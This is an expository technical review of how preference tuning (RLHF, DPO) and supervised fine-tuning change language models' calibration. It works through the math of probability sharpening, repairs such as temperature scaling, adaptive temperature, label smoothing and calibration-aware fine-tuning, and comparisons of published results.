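$$\log\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}+\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}$$

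The left side is the log-odds of $a$ against $b$. Tuning adds the reward gap, divided by $\beta$, to the reference model's log-odds.

Suppose the reference model gives Jefferson 70% and Adams 30%, the reward is 1 higher for Jefferson than for Adams, and $\beta=0.5$. Jefferson's log-odds rise from 0.85 to 2.85, and its probability rises to 94.5%. If answers of this kind are right 70% of the time, the reference model is calibrated and the tuned model is overconfident by 24.5 percentage points.

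A better reward model wouldn't necessarily prevent this. *Optimal Use of Preferences* analyses an ideal reward that equals each response's probability of being acceptable. In the example, the rewards would be 0.7 and 0.3, and with $\beta=0.1$ the tuned model would give Jefferson a probability of 99.2%. The underlying reason, described in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), is that reinforcement learning encourages a model to produce high-scoring responses with high probability instead of matching their frequency in a training distribution.

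Disagreement among raters leads to the same problem. If a share $p$ of raters prefers $a$ to $b$, a reward model that fits their choices exactly has a reward gap of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The tuned model's odds are then

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) note that $\beta$ is typically between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. If 80% of raters prefer response $a$ and the reference model is equally likely to produce either response, the ideal tuned model produces $a$ 99.9999% of the time when $\beta=0.1$.

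*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that even $\beta=1$ doesn't reproduce the raters' preferences unless the reference model gives both answers equal probability. If the reference model gives one answer 70% and 70% of raters also prefer it, the tuned model gives it 84%, because the odds multiply.

These are the ideal solutions, which training may not reach. A temperature of 2.5 corrected the Anthropic models' confidence, a much smaller correction than a 10th power would require. The reward applies to whole responses to ordinary prompts, so the formula doesn't directly give the probabilities of the letters A to D on an exam question. Xiao and colleagues argue that the tendency to concentrate probability on one response carries over to the letters. That would explain why aligned models strongly prefer one option whether or not it is correct.

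### When one temperature can undo the change

Whether a temperature can reverse the sharpening depends on how the reward relates to the original probabilities. Suppose the reward rises in proportion to the reference log-probability, so that $r(y)=c\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ plus a constant. Then

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+c/\beta},$$

which is exactly what a lower temperature does. With an exponent of 2.5, an answer at 70% against one rival rises to 89%. Dividing the tuned model's logits by 2.5 restores the original 70%, and the same temperature works for every other question.

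*Verbalized Sampling* (2025) reports that annotators tend to prefer familiar, typical text, and finds evidence of this bias in preference datasets. A base model gives typical text high probability, so a reward model trained on these preferences may partly reward text for being probable.

Rewards can also favour an answer for reasons unrelated to its probability. *Open Problems* gives the example of a reward model that learns to favour responses that sound confident, because these are more often correct in the base model's output. Suppose that one of two answers always sounds more confident and gets an extra reward of 1, with $\beta=0.5$. The table compares this fixed bonus with the proportional reward, for three questions on which the reference model gives that answer different probabilities:

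| Reference probability | Proportional reward | Then $T=2.5$ | Fixed bonus | Then $T=3.36$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 89% | 70% | 94.5% | 70% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 88% | 64% |
| 30% | 11% | 30% | 76% | 58% |

After the fixed bonus, a temperature of 3.36 corrects the probability for the first question but leaves the third answer at 58% instead of 30%. No temperature can bring that answer below 50%, because the bonus has turned it from the less likely answer into the model's first choice. A single temperature cannot undo the bonus on every question because temperature scales the log-odds, while the bonus adds a constant to them.

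GPT-4's post-training must have changed more than temperature. OpenAI found large accuracy gains after RLHF on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions. A pure temperature change would have left the model's top choices the same, and therefore its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Here the reward favoured more accurate answers, so completely reversing its effect would also undo the improvement.

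### How well one temperature works in practice

Xiao and colleagues measured how much of the error a single temperature removes. They tested one RLHF model, Vicuna, and three DPO models on 2,000 questions pooled from MMLU and two other datasets. They chose each model's temperature to minimise ECE on validation questions. They also tried calibration-aware fine-tuning, which trains the model to give the correct letter on 3,000 questions from the same datasets. To see whether the repairs transferred, they tested them on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions they had not used for fitting. The ECEs, for first choices only and in percent, were:

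| Model | Pooled exams: tuned | With temperature | With fine-tuning | ARC: tuned | With temperature | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 19.5 | 11.3 | 2.4 | 12.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15.6 | 6.7 | 5.4 | 13.3 | 11.6 | 2.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 | 8.0 | 6.5 | 13.2 | 9.9 | 4.2 |

Adjusting the temperature removed 42% to 60% of the calibration error on the pooled exams, and between 12% and 74% on ARC. Much of the miscalibration therefore behaves like a change of scale, but a sizeable part doesn't. Fine-tuning reduced the error on the pooled exams more than adjusting the temperature did for all four models, and it raised their accuracy by one to four points. On ARC, it was clearly better only for OLMo and Mistral.

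Training the models to predict the text of the questions as well as the answers raised Llama's accuracy on the pooled exams from 62% to 83%. But its expected calibration error (ECE) was 9.0%, even with a term in the loss that penalised miscalibration, compared with 2.4% for fine-tuning without the question text.

The best temperature also differs between models. Among the six chat models Hu tested as content moderators, it ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) found a similar difference on yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Higher temperatures improved the ECE and Brier score of Gemma-31B, while Qwen2.5-72B started with a lower ECE and changed less. The Anthropic result therefore supports using one temperature across tasks for a given model, but not using 2.5 for every model.

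When a model chooses between two options, rescaling its probabilities with a temperature does not change how its answers rank by confidence across items. Hu's models had error rates 7 to 14 percentage points lower when they abstained on the least confident half of the items than when they abstained at random. Rescaling would make their probabilities more accurate but would not change which items they abstained on.

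### A temperature for each token

In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) address the limits of a single temperature by letting it vary from token to token. They add a single transformer layer that takes the chat model's final hidden states and outputs a number $\tau$ for each position. The method multiplies all the logits at that position by $e^{\tau}$, which is equivalent to using a temperature of $e^{-\tau}$. The most likely next token stays the same, but the model can become less confident in one context and more confident in another.

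The small network learns from Alpaca GPT-4, a set of instructions and responses unrelated to the test questions. Its loss depends on whether the chat model's most likely token matches the token $y$ in the example response:

$$\ell=\begin{cases}-(1-\alpha)\log \hat p_y & \text{if it matches,}\\[4pt] -\dfrac{\alpha}{|V|}\displaystyle\sum_{i\in V}\log \hat p_i & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

$V$ is the vocabulary, $\hat p_i$ is the rescaled probability of token $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second case. When the chat model is wrong, the loss pushes its probabilities towards a uniform distribution, whereas ordinary log loss would only raise the probability of the correct token. Xie and colleagues point out that learning varying temperatures with ordinary log loss can make a model more confident when it is wrong.

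They tested three chat models on MMLU, on TriviaQA, which asks for short factual answers, and on TruthfulQA with free-text answers. The ECEs, in percent, were:

| Model and task | No correction | One temperature | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MMLU | 29.8 | 27.0 | 12.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 22.1 | 18.7 | 6.9 |
| Llama-2-7B, TruthfulQA | 50.7 | 49.2 | 19.7 |
| Qwen-7B, MMLU | 14.1 | 9.3 | 5.0 |
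| Qwen-7B, TriviaQA | 27.2 | 26.9 | 25.4 |
| Qwen-7B, TruthfulQA | 37.2 | 31.3 | 16.5 |
| Llama-2-13B, MMLU | 22.8 | 17.5 | 9.2 |
| Llama-2-13B, TriviaQA | 15.0 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Llama-2-13B, TruthfulQA | 48.4 | 44.3 | 19.2 |

The adaptive method had the lower ECE in all nine rows, often by a wide margin. But the single temperature was at a disadvantage, because the researchers fitted it on all the response tokens in Alpaca GPT-4, and they note that few of those tokens carry facts or answers. The best temperature for the whole text therefore may not suit an exam question. Xiao and colleagues fitted a single temperature on exam questions and removed more of the calibration error.

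The loss function accounts for part of the gain. On MMLU, the adaptive method's calibration error for Llama-2-7B was 12.5% with the special loss, compared with 14.9% and 22.6% with two more conventional losses. The single temperature was fitted with ordinary log loss, so the two methods differ in both their loss function and how they set the temperature.

Varying the temperature can also change which answers look most reliable. For Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA, the adaptive method had a slightly lower ECE than the single temperature, but its Brier score was worse (0.200 compared with 0.185) and no better than the uncorrected model's. The adaptive temperatures seem to have made the model's confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones on this task, which ECE alone would not show.

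### Temperature in generated text

A temperature that corrects a model's confidence on exam questions may be too high for generating text. Slocum and colleagues sampled short stories from a DPO model at a temperature of 1.4 and got many non-words. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026), which tests whether models can sample from specified probability distributions, several models often failed to produce valid outputs at 1.5. Developers can avoid this problem by generating text at the usual temperature and using the higher one only to calculate confidence.

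Rescaling the probabilities of each token separately can change which whole response is most likely. Suppose one two-token response has probability 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, and another has 0.4 × 1, or 40%. If each token has at most two possible values, a temperature of 2 changes these to 33% and 45%, making the second response more likely.

Slocum and colleagues instead build the temperature into preference training. The KL penalty does two jobs: it keeps the model close to the reference and it keeps its output varied. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives each job its own weight:

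$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,r(y)+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

$H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the model's responses, and $H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is the average of $-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ over them. The ideal solution is the ordinary RLHF or DPO solution with every response's probability raised to the power $\beta/\alpha$ and then normalised. Setting $\alpha$ above $\beta$ therefore acts as a temperature of $\alpha/\beta$ on whole responses and preserves their ranking by probability. Slocum and colleagues found less overconfidence and better calibration with this method on standard multiple-choice benchmarks. In the ideal case, though, the method, like any single temperature, can't remove a bonus that the reward gives to some answers and not others.

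A more recent repair, *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), fits the calibration parameters while adapting the model. One objective discourages overconfidence, and another preserves the model's ability to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the pre-trained model to correct the tuned model's confidence without changing the tuned model's parameters. It requires access to the pre-trained model, but Xiao and colleagues point out that often only the tuned model is available.

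## Separating supervised fine-tuning from preference optimisation

A released chat model has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and then RLHF or DPO, so comparing it with its base model can't show which stage changed its confidence. Researchers who measured the stages separately disagree. Some found that SFT harms calibration and that RLHF adds little further harm. Others found that SFT does little harm, or even restores calibration, and attribute the harm to preference optimisation.

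Most of the conflict seems to come from differences in training data. SFT can use anything from chat responses to exam questions with their correct answers. Chat data tends to make a calibrated base model somewhat overconfident, whereas exam questions can correct a model that is already overconfident.

### Fine-tuning on chat responses

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the base model LLaMA-7B on one of two datasets. Alpaca has 52,000 instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 seed tasks. The other dataset has 11,000 English examples that volunteers wrote for OpenAssistant. The researchers cut the datasets to equal size when comparing them and trained for three passes through the data. They either updated all the weights or used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of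 added ones.

The study measured expected calibration error (ECE) on three tasks: predicting a token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia passage, and answering MMLU questions. Fine-tuning generally made calibration worse. Full fine-tuning on Alpaca did the most harm, and the harm grew with each epoch. Fine-tuning on OpenAssistant did less harm. With LoRA, ECE often changed by only about 0.001 as training went on. Accuracy stayed broadly stable, so most of the change in calibration must have come from changes in the models' confidence.

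On MMLU, however, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than the base model after one epoch, perhaps because it had learned to follow the instructions. Further epochs made its calibration worse. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca harms calibration more than OpenAssistant does because its responses are less varied. But the two datasets also differ in style and in who wrote them, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

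They then applied RLHF to the Alpaca-tuned model for three epochs and found no significant further rise in ECE. This is weak evidence that RLHF does not harm calibration, because the starting model was already miscalibrated and they used LoRA for this stage, which had done little harm in their SFT experiments. The feedback also came from GPT-4's rankings instead of from humans.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested SFT on newer base models and many languages. They scored each multiple-choice question by how probable the model found each candidate answer. The table gives averages over the 42 languages of GlobalMMLU, a translated version of MMLU, for two of their training datasets (all figures are percentages):

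| Model | SFT data | Accuracy: base | After SFT | ECE: base | After SFT | SFT with label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | OpenHermes | 32.6 | 37.2 | 5.1 | 31.7 | 4.4 |
| Gemma2-2B | Tulu 3 | 32.6 | 35.9 | 5.1 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-7B | OpenHermes | 35.4 | 37.2 | 4.1 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Tulu 3 | 35.4 | 39.1 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | OpenHermes | 43.1 | 43.9 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
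| Llama-3.1-8B | Tulu 3 | 43.1 | 44.0 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 3.8 |

SFT raised the ECE in every row. The rise was one to three points for Mistral but 27 points for Gemma trained on OpenHermes. If that Gemma model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 69%, compared with at most 38% for the base model. SFT raised its accuracy by less than five points.

Huang and colleagues conclude that SFT raises confidence with little or no gain in accuracy, even in languages missing from the SFT data. In Yoruba, for example, confidence rose but accuracy didn't. But average accuracy rose in every row of the table, including by 4 to 12 points on MMLU-ProX, a harder test with up to ten options per question. On that test, Mistral's ECE fell from 15.0% to about 13% after SFT. So whether SFT worsens calibration depends on how much accuracy rises along with confidence.

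Label smoothing lowered the ECE in all twelve comparisons on the two tests and never reduced accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The method, which had already improved calibration in image classifiers, softens the training labels. With a smoothing rate of 10%, the model is trained to give each token in the example response a probability of about 90% instead of 100%. This limits confidence regardless of the model's accuracy, and the right amount of smoothing may differ between datasets.

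### Fine-tuning on questions with correct answers

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) found the opposite in *Know When You're Wrong*. They trained three versions of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps, one each with SFT, DPO and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded correct answers. They measured token-level confidence on four multiple-choice tasks and used a form of P(True) on three tasks with open-ended answers.

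The first two columns below average the four multiple-choice tasks, and the last two average all seven:

| Version | Accuracy (%) | Mean confidence (%) | ECE (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 82.0 | 98.5 | 16.3 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 88.7 | 88.2 | 3.4 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 85.5 | 99.4 | 13.5 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 87.5 | 99.4 | 11.7 | 0.785 |

SFT lowered confidence by ten points and raised accuracy by nearly seven, which almost completely closed the gap between them. It also made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

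The abstract states that GRPO and DPO degraded the reliability of confidence, but both methods lowered the ECE. The paper attributes the lower ECE to higher accuracy. The multiple-choice results support this explanation, because confidence was already so close to 100% that it could hardly rise, so any gain in accuracy narrowed the gap between the two. AUROC barely changed with GRPO and fell by two points with DPO. The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that GRPO and DPO did not correct the model's overconfidence and that DPO made its confidence slightly less informative.

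Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already gone through reinforcement learning, so it started out overconfident, and the experiment also doesn't test what SFT does to a base model. The SFT data consisted of 5,000 examples per task from the training sets of the same benchmarks, and included answers that the model had to judge as right or wrong. Log loss on such examples directly rewards accurate estimates of correctness, unlike log loss on chat responses.

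The DPO version also used unusual rejected responses, which were randomly chosen wrong labels or, for the open-ended tasks, empty strings. Ordinary preference data compares two plausible responses, and the rejected one may be factually correct.

Better calibration made the model's confidence more useful for deciding when to look up documents. Xie, Liu and Yao built a system that does so only when confidence falls below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of trivia questions that triggered a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because most of the model's confidence values were close to zero or one. With the SFT version, the share rose from 2% to 84%, so a developer could choose almost any balance between the number of lookups and accuracy.

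### Three stages of one model

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) made the cleanest comparison of SFT with DPO in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They tested the base model Mistral-7B, a version with SFT, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. This fits the small rise in ECE that Huang and colleagues found when they fine-tuned Mistral-7B. However, the comparison covers only one lineage and can't show what DPO would do without SFT first.

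Nakkiran and colleagues measured sampled-answer confidence, the share of 50 responses that gave the most common answer. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using four sets of trivia and maths questions. Nearly all base models that answered in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, whatever their size. Many of the chat versions were miscalibrated, typically overconfident.

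The base models' calibration is surprising because nothing in their training refers to the meaning of an answer. In training, "Paris" and "It's Paris" are just different sequences of tokens.

### Why predicting text can calibrate answers

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by arguing that a miscalibrated model could easily reduce its loss. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% to its most likely answer on each of a group of questions, but that answer matches the reference answer on only 60% of them. The model could reduce its log loss by slightly lowering the probability of its most likely answer whenever that probability is 70%.

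The size of the saving follows from a short calculation. Let $c$ be the probability of the favourite answer, in any wording, and $a$ the share of questions on which it is right. Multiply the probability of every wording of that answer by $e^w$, then rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to one. The average log loss changes by

$$\Delta(w)=\log\bigl(1-c+c\,e^{w}\bigr)-a\,w.$$

The slope of this curve at $w=0$ is $c-a$, the overconfidence gap. A slightly negative $w$ lowers the loss if the model is overconfident, and a slightly positive $w$ lowers it if the model is underconfident. If the gap is zero, no value of $w$ helps, because the curve is convex and $w=0$ is already its lowest point. A model is therefore calibrated at every level of confidence exactly when no adjustment of this kind can reduce its loss. In the example, the best choice is $w=-0.44$, which lowers confidence to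 60% and reduces log loss by 0.023 per question.

This equivalence is proved, but Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that training on text finds any adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. They point out that developers of language models watch the log loss on held-out text and stop before it rises. Developers of image classifiers often keep training to improve accuracy while the log loss gets worse, as happened with the networks that Guo and colleagues studied.

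What remains is whether the adjustment is easy to learn. A language model can't change the probability of a whole answer directly, since it produces one token at a time. To carry out the adjustment, it would have to change the probability $p(t)$ of each possible next token $t$ to

$$\tilde p(t)\propto p(t)\,\bigl(1-g_t+g_t\,e^{w}\bigr),$$

where $g_t$ is the probability that the response will end up giving the favourite answer if it continues with $t$. The model therefore needs some internal estimate of what it is about to answer and how likely that answer is. It doesn't need to know whether the answer is right. For the capital of France, such an estimate is plausible from the first token.

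The researchers tested this on Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They trained a small LoRA add-on to predict, from a maths question alone, how often the model would give each answer. Where the add-on predicted this well, the model also tended to be well calibrated. The correlation supports the explanation but doesn't prove that training calibrated the models in this way.

An adjustment that brings a model's confidence closer to its accuracy lowers the log loss on correct answers, but it need not raise the reward in RLHF or the probability of a preferred response in DPO. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect either calibration or overconfidence after such training. Models tend towards overconfidence because optimising for a reward sharpens their probabilities.

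SFT keeps the log loss, which encourages calibration only on data like the training examples, and only while the loss on fresh examples keeps falling. Repeated passes through a small set of chat responses can break both conditions. The theory is therefore compatible with both the damage that Zhu and colleagues measured, which grew with each epoch, and the improvement in *Know When You're Wrong*, where training and test questions came from the same benchmarks.

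### Underconfidence after step-by-step reasoning

The explanation also implies that calibration may fail when a model reasons step by step before answering. A model that has to work through a problem usually can't predict its final answer at the first token, so it can't easily make the adjustment. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated on maths problems when they answered immediately but underconfident when they reasoned first.

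This happens because the answer chosen by vote is more accurate than a single sample. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts at a problem reach the right answer. That answer wins the vote, but with a confidence of only 60%. If this happens on nearly every problem, accuracy is close to 100% and the model is underconfident by about 40 points.

The result depends on scoring the most common answer. Scoring one random attempt per problem instead would give an accuracy of 60% in this example, the same as the confidence, so a user who sees a single response would not find the model underconfident.

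Chat models that reasoned before answering were also underconfident on grade-school maths, but overconfident on a harder set of mostly competition-level problems. So post-training doesn't raise every kind of confidence on every task.

### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of aligned models to preference collapse, in which a model favours one response more strongly than people do. In the earlier example, tuning turned an 80% preference among raters into near-certainty.

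DPO can lead to collapse because its loss keeps falling as the model's preference grows. The margin $m$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. It measures how much more the log-probability of the preferred response $y_w$ has risen, relative to the reference model, than that of the rejected response $y_l$. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-\beta m})$. With $\beta=0.1$, it is 0.69 at the start of training, 0.31 at a margin of 10 and 0.13 at a margin of 20. It reaches 0.05 at a margin of about 29.7, at which point the odds of $y_w$ against $y_l$ have grown by a factor of about 8 trillion. If $y_w$ wins every comparison, the loss never reaches a minimum, and only competing examples or the end of training stop the margin from growing.

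If raters disagreed about a pair, the loss would be lowest at a finite margin. If 20% of them preferred $y_l$, the best margin would be about 14. But when each pair is compared only once, the dataset records a single winner, however close the judgement was.

Two responses of 300 tokens can reach a margin of 30 with a change of about 5% in the probability of every token, so a margin that large doesn't necessarily mean extreme confidence in each token. If each response is a single letter, the whole margin falls on one token. We therefore can't tell from the formula alone how much preference training on long responses will affect the probabilities of the answer letters on an exam question.

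The overconfidence of the four aligned models that Xiao and colleagues tested is consistent with collapse also affecting answer letters, but they didn't test this directly by varying the margin and measuring the effect on exam questions. The DPO experiment in *Know When You're Wrong* is closer to the single-letter case because many of its training pairs consisted of a correct label and a wrong one. It used a $\beta$ of 0.05, which requires twice the margin that 0.1 does for the same loss, and the resulting model had a mean confidence of over 99% on the multiple-choice tasks.

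### Calibration-aware fine-tuning

If preference training concentrates probability on one letter regardless of whether it is right, fine-tuning with log loss on exam questions and their correct answers should counteract this. Xiao and colleagues based their calibration-aware fine-tuning on this idea, and it removed most of the calibration error on the pooled exams. The training was light, with five passes through the data and a variant of LoRA.

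The repair also left the models about as good at chatting as before. GPT-4 preferred the repaired version's responses to the original's 52% of the time for Llama, 46% for Vicuna, 47% for Mistral and 62% for OLMo. All four models also became slightly more accurate at picking the better of two responses. The repair therefore removed much of the overconfidence while preserving most of what the models had learned from preference training.

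Label smoothing improved calibration less than it did in Huang and colleagues' SFT experiments. On the pooled exams, it reduced ECE only from 19.5% to 19.0% for the Llama model and from 20.1% to 18.7% for Mistral. OLMo's ECE fell more, from 15.6% to 10.1%.

The version that also learned to predict the question text needed an extra step to limit its calibration error. Before each pass through the data, the researchers sorted the training questions into bins by the model's confidence, measured its accuracy in each bin, and used that accuracy as the target for the model's top answer. A second term in the loss penalised the squared distance from these targets. Accuracy reached 90% without this term, but calibration was poor, while training on this term alone made the model drift towards guessing, with an ECE near zero and 25% accuracy.

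They explain the trade-off with two regimes, separated by the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model could reach. A model below this threshold (the calibratable regime) can become calibrated without losing accuracy, but a model above it (the non-calibratable regime) must keep some calibration error. In their account, aligned models usually start below the threshold, and training on the question text pushes them above it.

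As the ten-prediction example showed, a model of any accuracy can have an ECE of zero if its confidence always equals its overall accuracy. The threshold therefore can't be a general limit on accurate models. The regimes are better understood as describing what a particular network tends to reach with a particular training method.

The extra accuracy may also be specific to the training datasets. On the pooled exams, the Llama version trained on the question text was 19 points more accurate than the simpler version, but on ARC-Challenge, which neither had trained on, both scored 80%. For the other three models, training on the question text also gave large gains on the pooled exams but no clear advantage on ARC.

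### Which differences explain the conflict

The table sets the SFT experiments side by side, including the calibration-aware fine-tuning, which in its simpler form is SFT on exam questions:

| Study | Starting model | Training examples | Calibration error after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Base | Chat responses | Generally higher |
| Huang and colleagues | Base | Chat responses | Higher in 10 of 12 comparisons |
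| Nakkiran and colleagues | Base | Chat responses | Lower than after DPO |
| Xie, Liu and Yao | Chat model | Questions with correct answers | Down from 16.3% to 3.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Chat models | Questions with correct answers | Down from 14–20% to 2–7% |

The training data and the starting model both line up with the results. Since they always change together, these experiments can't fully separate them. A base model with an ECE of 2% has little room to improve, and a chat model with an ECE of 16% has a lot. The end points are closer than the opposing conclusions suggest: Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of about 7% on GlobalMMLU after SFT had "harmed" it, and Qwen3-4B had 3.4% after SFT had "repaired" it. (The tests differ, so the comparison is rough.)

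Differences in how the studies measured confidence can't explain the main conflict. Huang and colleagues compared the probabilities of multiple-choice answers, as did Xiao and colleagues, and Xie, Liu and Yao on four of their tasks, yet the results point in opposite directions. Differences in measurement may explain some smaller disagreements. For example, Zhu and colleagues found that the token probabilities of larger base models were generally better calibrated, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend in sampled answers.

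The length of training matters in some settings but doesn't determine calibration on its own. More epochs made calibration worse in the chat experiments of Zhu and colleagues, but five passes through 3,000 exam questions improved it in those of Xiao and colleagues. The learning rate, which scales the size of each training step, could also contribute. Both repairs used a rate of 0.000005, a quarter of the rate Zhu and colleagues used for full fine-tuning.

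On present evidence, SFT on chat data usually harms calibration somewhat, and preference optimisation can harm it considerably more. The Mistral model was miscalibrated after DPO, and RLHF had a large effect on Anthropic's models, which took a temperature of 2.5 to correct. The evidence that RLHF adds little harm comes mainly from a light round of LoRA training, and it doesn't outweigh these results.

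A better test would start from one base model and one chat model and fine-tune each on the two kinds of data separately, with the same number of steps and learning rate. Applying DPO to the four resulting models would show whether its effect depends on the earlier SFT.

### Sampling from a stated distribution

In a related experiment with no right or wrong answers, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked models to choose options at random with given probabilities, such as 70% for A and 30% for B. They made 200 requests for each of five distributions and compared the results with the target using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. In the 70/30 example, a model that always chooses A has a distance of 0.30.

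They tested every released stage of OLMo-2, a model whose developers published the full training pipeline. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that are verified as correct. SFT and DPO increased the distance by about the same amount, and RLVR increased it by less.

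To check that the change in weights was responsible, the researchers applied part of the SFT update, or slightly more than all of it, with the same prompt. The distance was 0.236 with none of the update, 0.317 with all of it and 0.410 with 125% of it. Further training alone didn't increase the distance. Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained further on a large amount of text and code without instructions, had a distance of 0.168, compared with 0.203 for its base model and 0.540 for the version trained to follow instructions.

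These distances measure how faithfully a model follows an instruction to randomise, not how well calibrated it is. A model could answer "heads" every time someone asks for a coin flip and still be calibrated on trivia questions. The OLMo-2 results are evidence that SFT can concentrate a model's probabilities before any preference training, and that DPO then concentrates them further.

A model that no longer samples from a distribution may still be able to describe it. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from American opinion surveys, each in the role of 100 different people. The distance between its pooled answers and the real survey results averaged 0.46. When they asked GPT-4o directly what percentage of people would choose each option, the distance fell to 0.22.

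## Reward models and the confidence that models state

GPT-4o described the results of opinion surveys better than it could imitate them. In 2023, researchers found a similar gap in chat models, whose stated confidence was often better calibrated than the confidence implied by their repeated answers. Later work on how RLHF changes stated confidence found that reward models tend to score a response higher when it comes with a high confidence rating, even if the response is poor.

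### Asking for a number in 2023

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five chat models, since replaced by newer ones, on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (science exam questions) and 817 from TruthfulQA. In their simplest prompt, they asked for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct. In another, they asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and scored the guess with the highest probability.

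Most of these models didn't reveal their token probabilities, so the comparison was with sampled-answer confidence, estimated from ten samples. Each cell gives the ECE in percent for sampled answers, then for one guess, then for four guesses:

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 14.0 / 6.8 / 5.4 | 25.6 / 23.4 / 6.5 | 45.1 / 38.9 / 20.3 |
| GPT-4 | 7.8 / 2.4 / 4.1 | 21.9 / 20.1 / 5.6 | 44.5 / 35.0 / 19.8 |
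| Claude 1 | 7.4 / 4.9 / 7.5 | 21.6 / 26.5 / 15.1 | 43.2 / 44.0 / 37.2 |
| Claude 2 | 8.9 / 7.2 / 7.2 | 18.1 / 20.4 / 4.8 | 40.9 / 34.5 / 27.4 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 15.1 / 7.1 / 6.9 | 26.6 / 19.6 / 10.5 | 40.5 / 38.6 / 23.1 |

Verbalised confidence had the lower ECE in 12 of 15 comparisons when the model gave one guess and in 14 of 15 when it gave four. Tian and colleagues took the idea of asking for several guesses from psychology studies in which people became less overconfident after considering alternatives. Phrases such as "almost certain" worked about as well as numbers, and reasoning step by step before answering didn't help.

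A lower ECE did not always mean more useful confidence. With one guess, Llama's ECE on TriviaQA was half what it was with sampling, but its Brier score after temperature scaling was worse (0.186 versus 0.156). The sampling method also picks the most common of ten answers, so the two methods can differ in accuracy. The prompt also affected ECE. When GPT-3.5 gave its guess first and its confidence in a second turn, its ECE on SciQ was 34.0%, worse than with sampling.

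Tian and colleagues show that some RLHF models could report uncertainty that their repeated answers did not reflect. But they didn't ask the same models for a numerical confidence before RLHF, so their results can't show whether RLHF raised or lowered verbalised confidence.

### Verbalised confidence before and after RLHF

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, made that comparison with two pairs of released models. One pair was an SFT version of Llama-3-8B and a version tuned further with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm widely used in RLHF. The other was Tulu-2-7B and its DPO version. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 10. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the SFT versions used a wide range of ratings, while the PPO and DPO versions gave mostly high ones.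 Results were similar on five other datasets.

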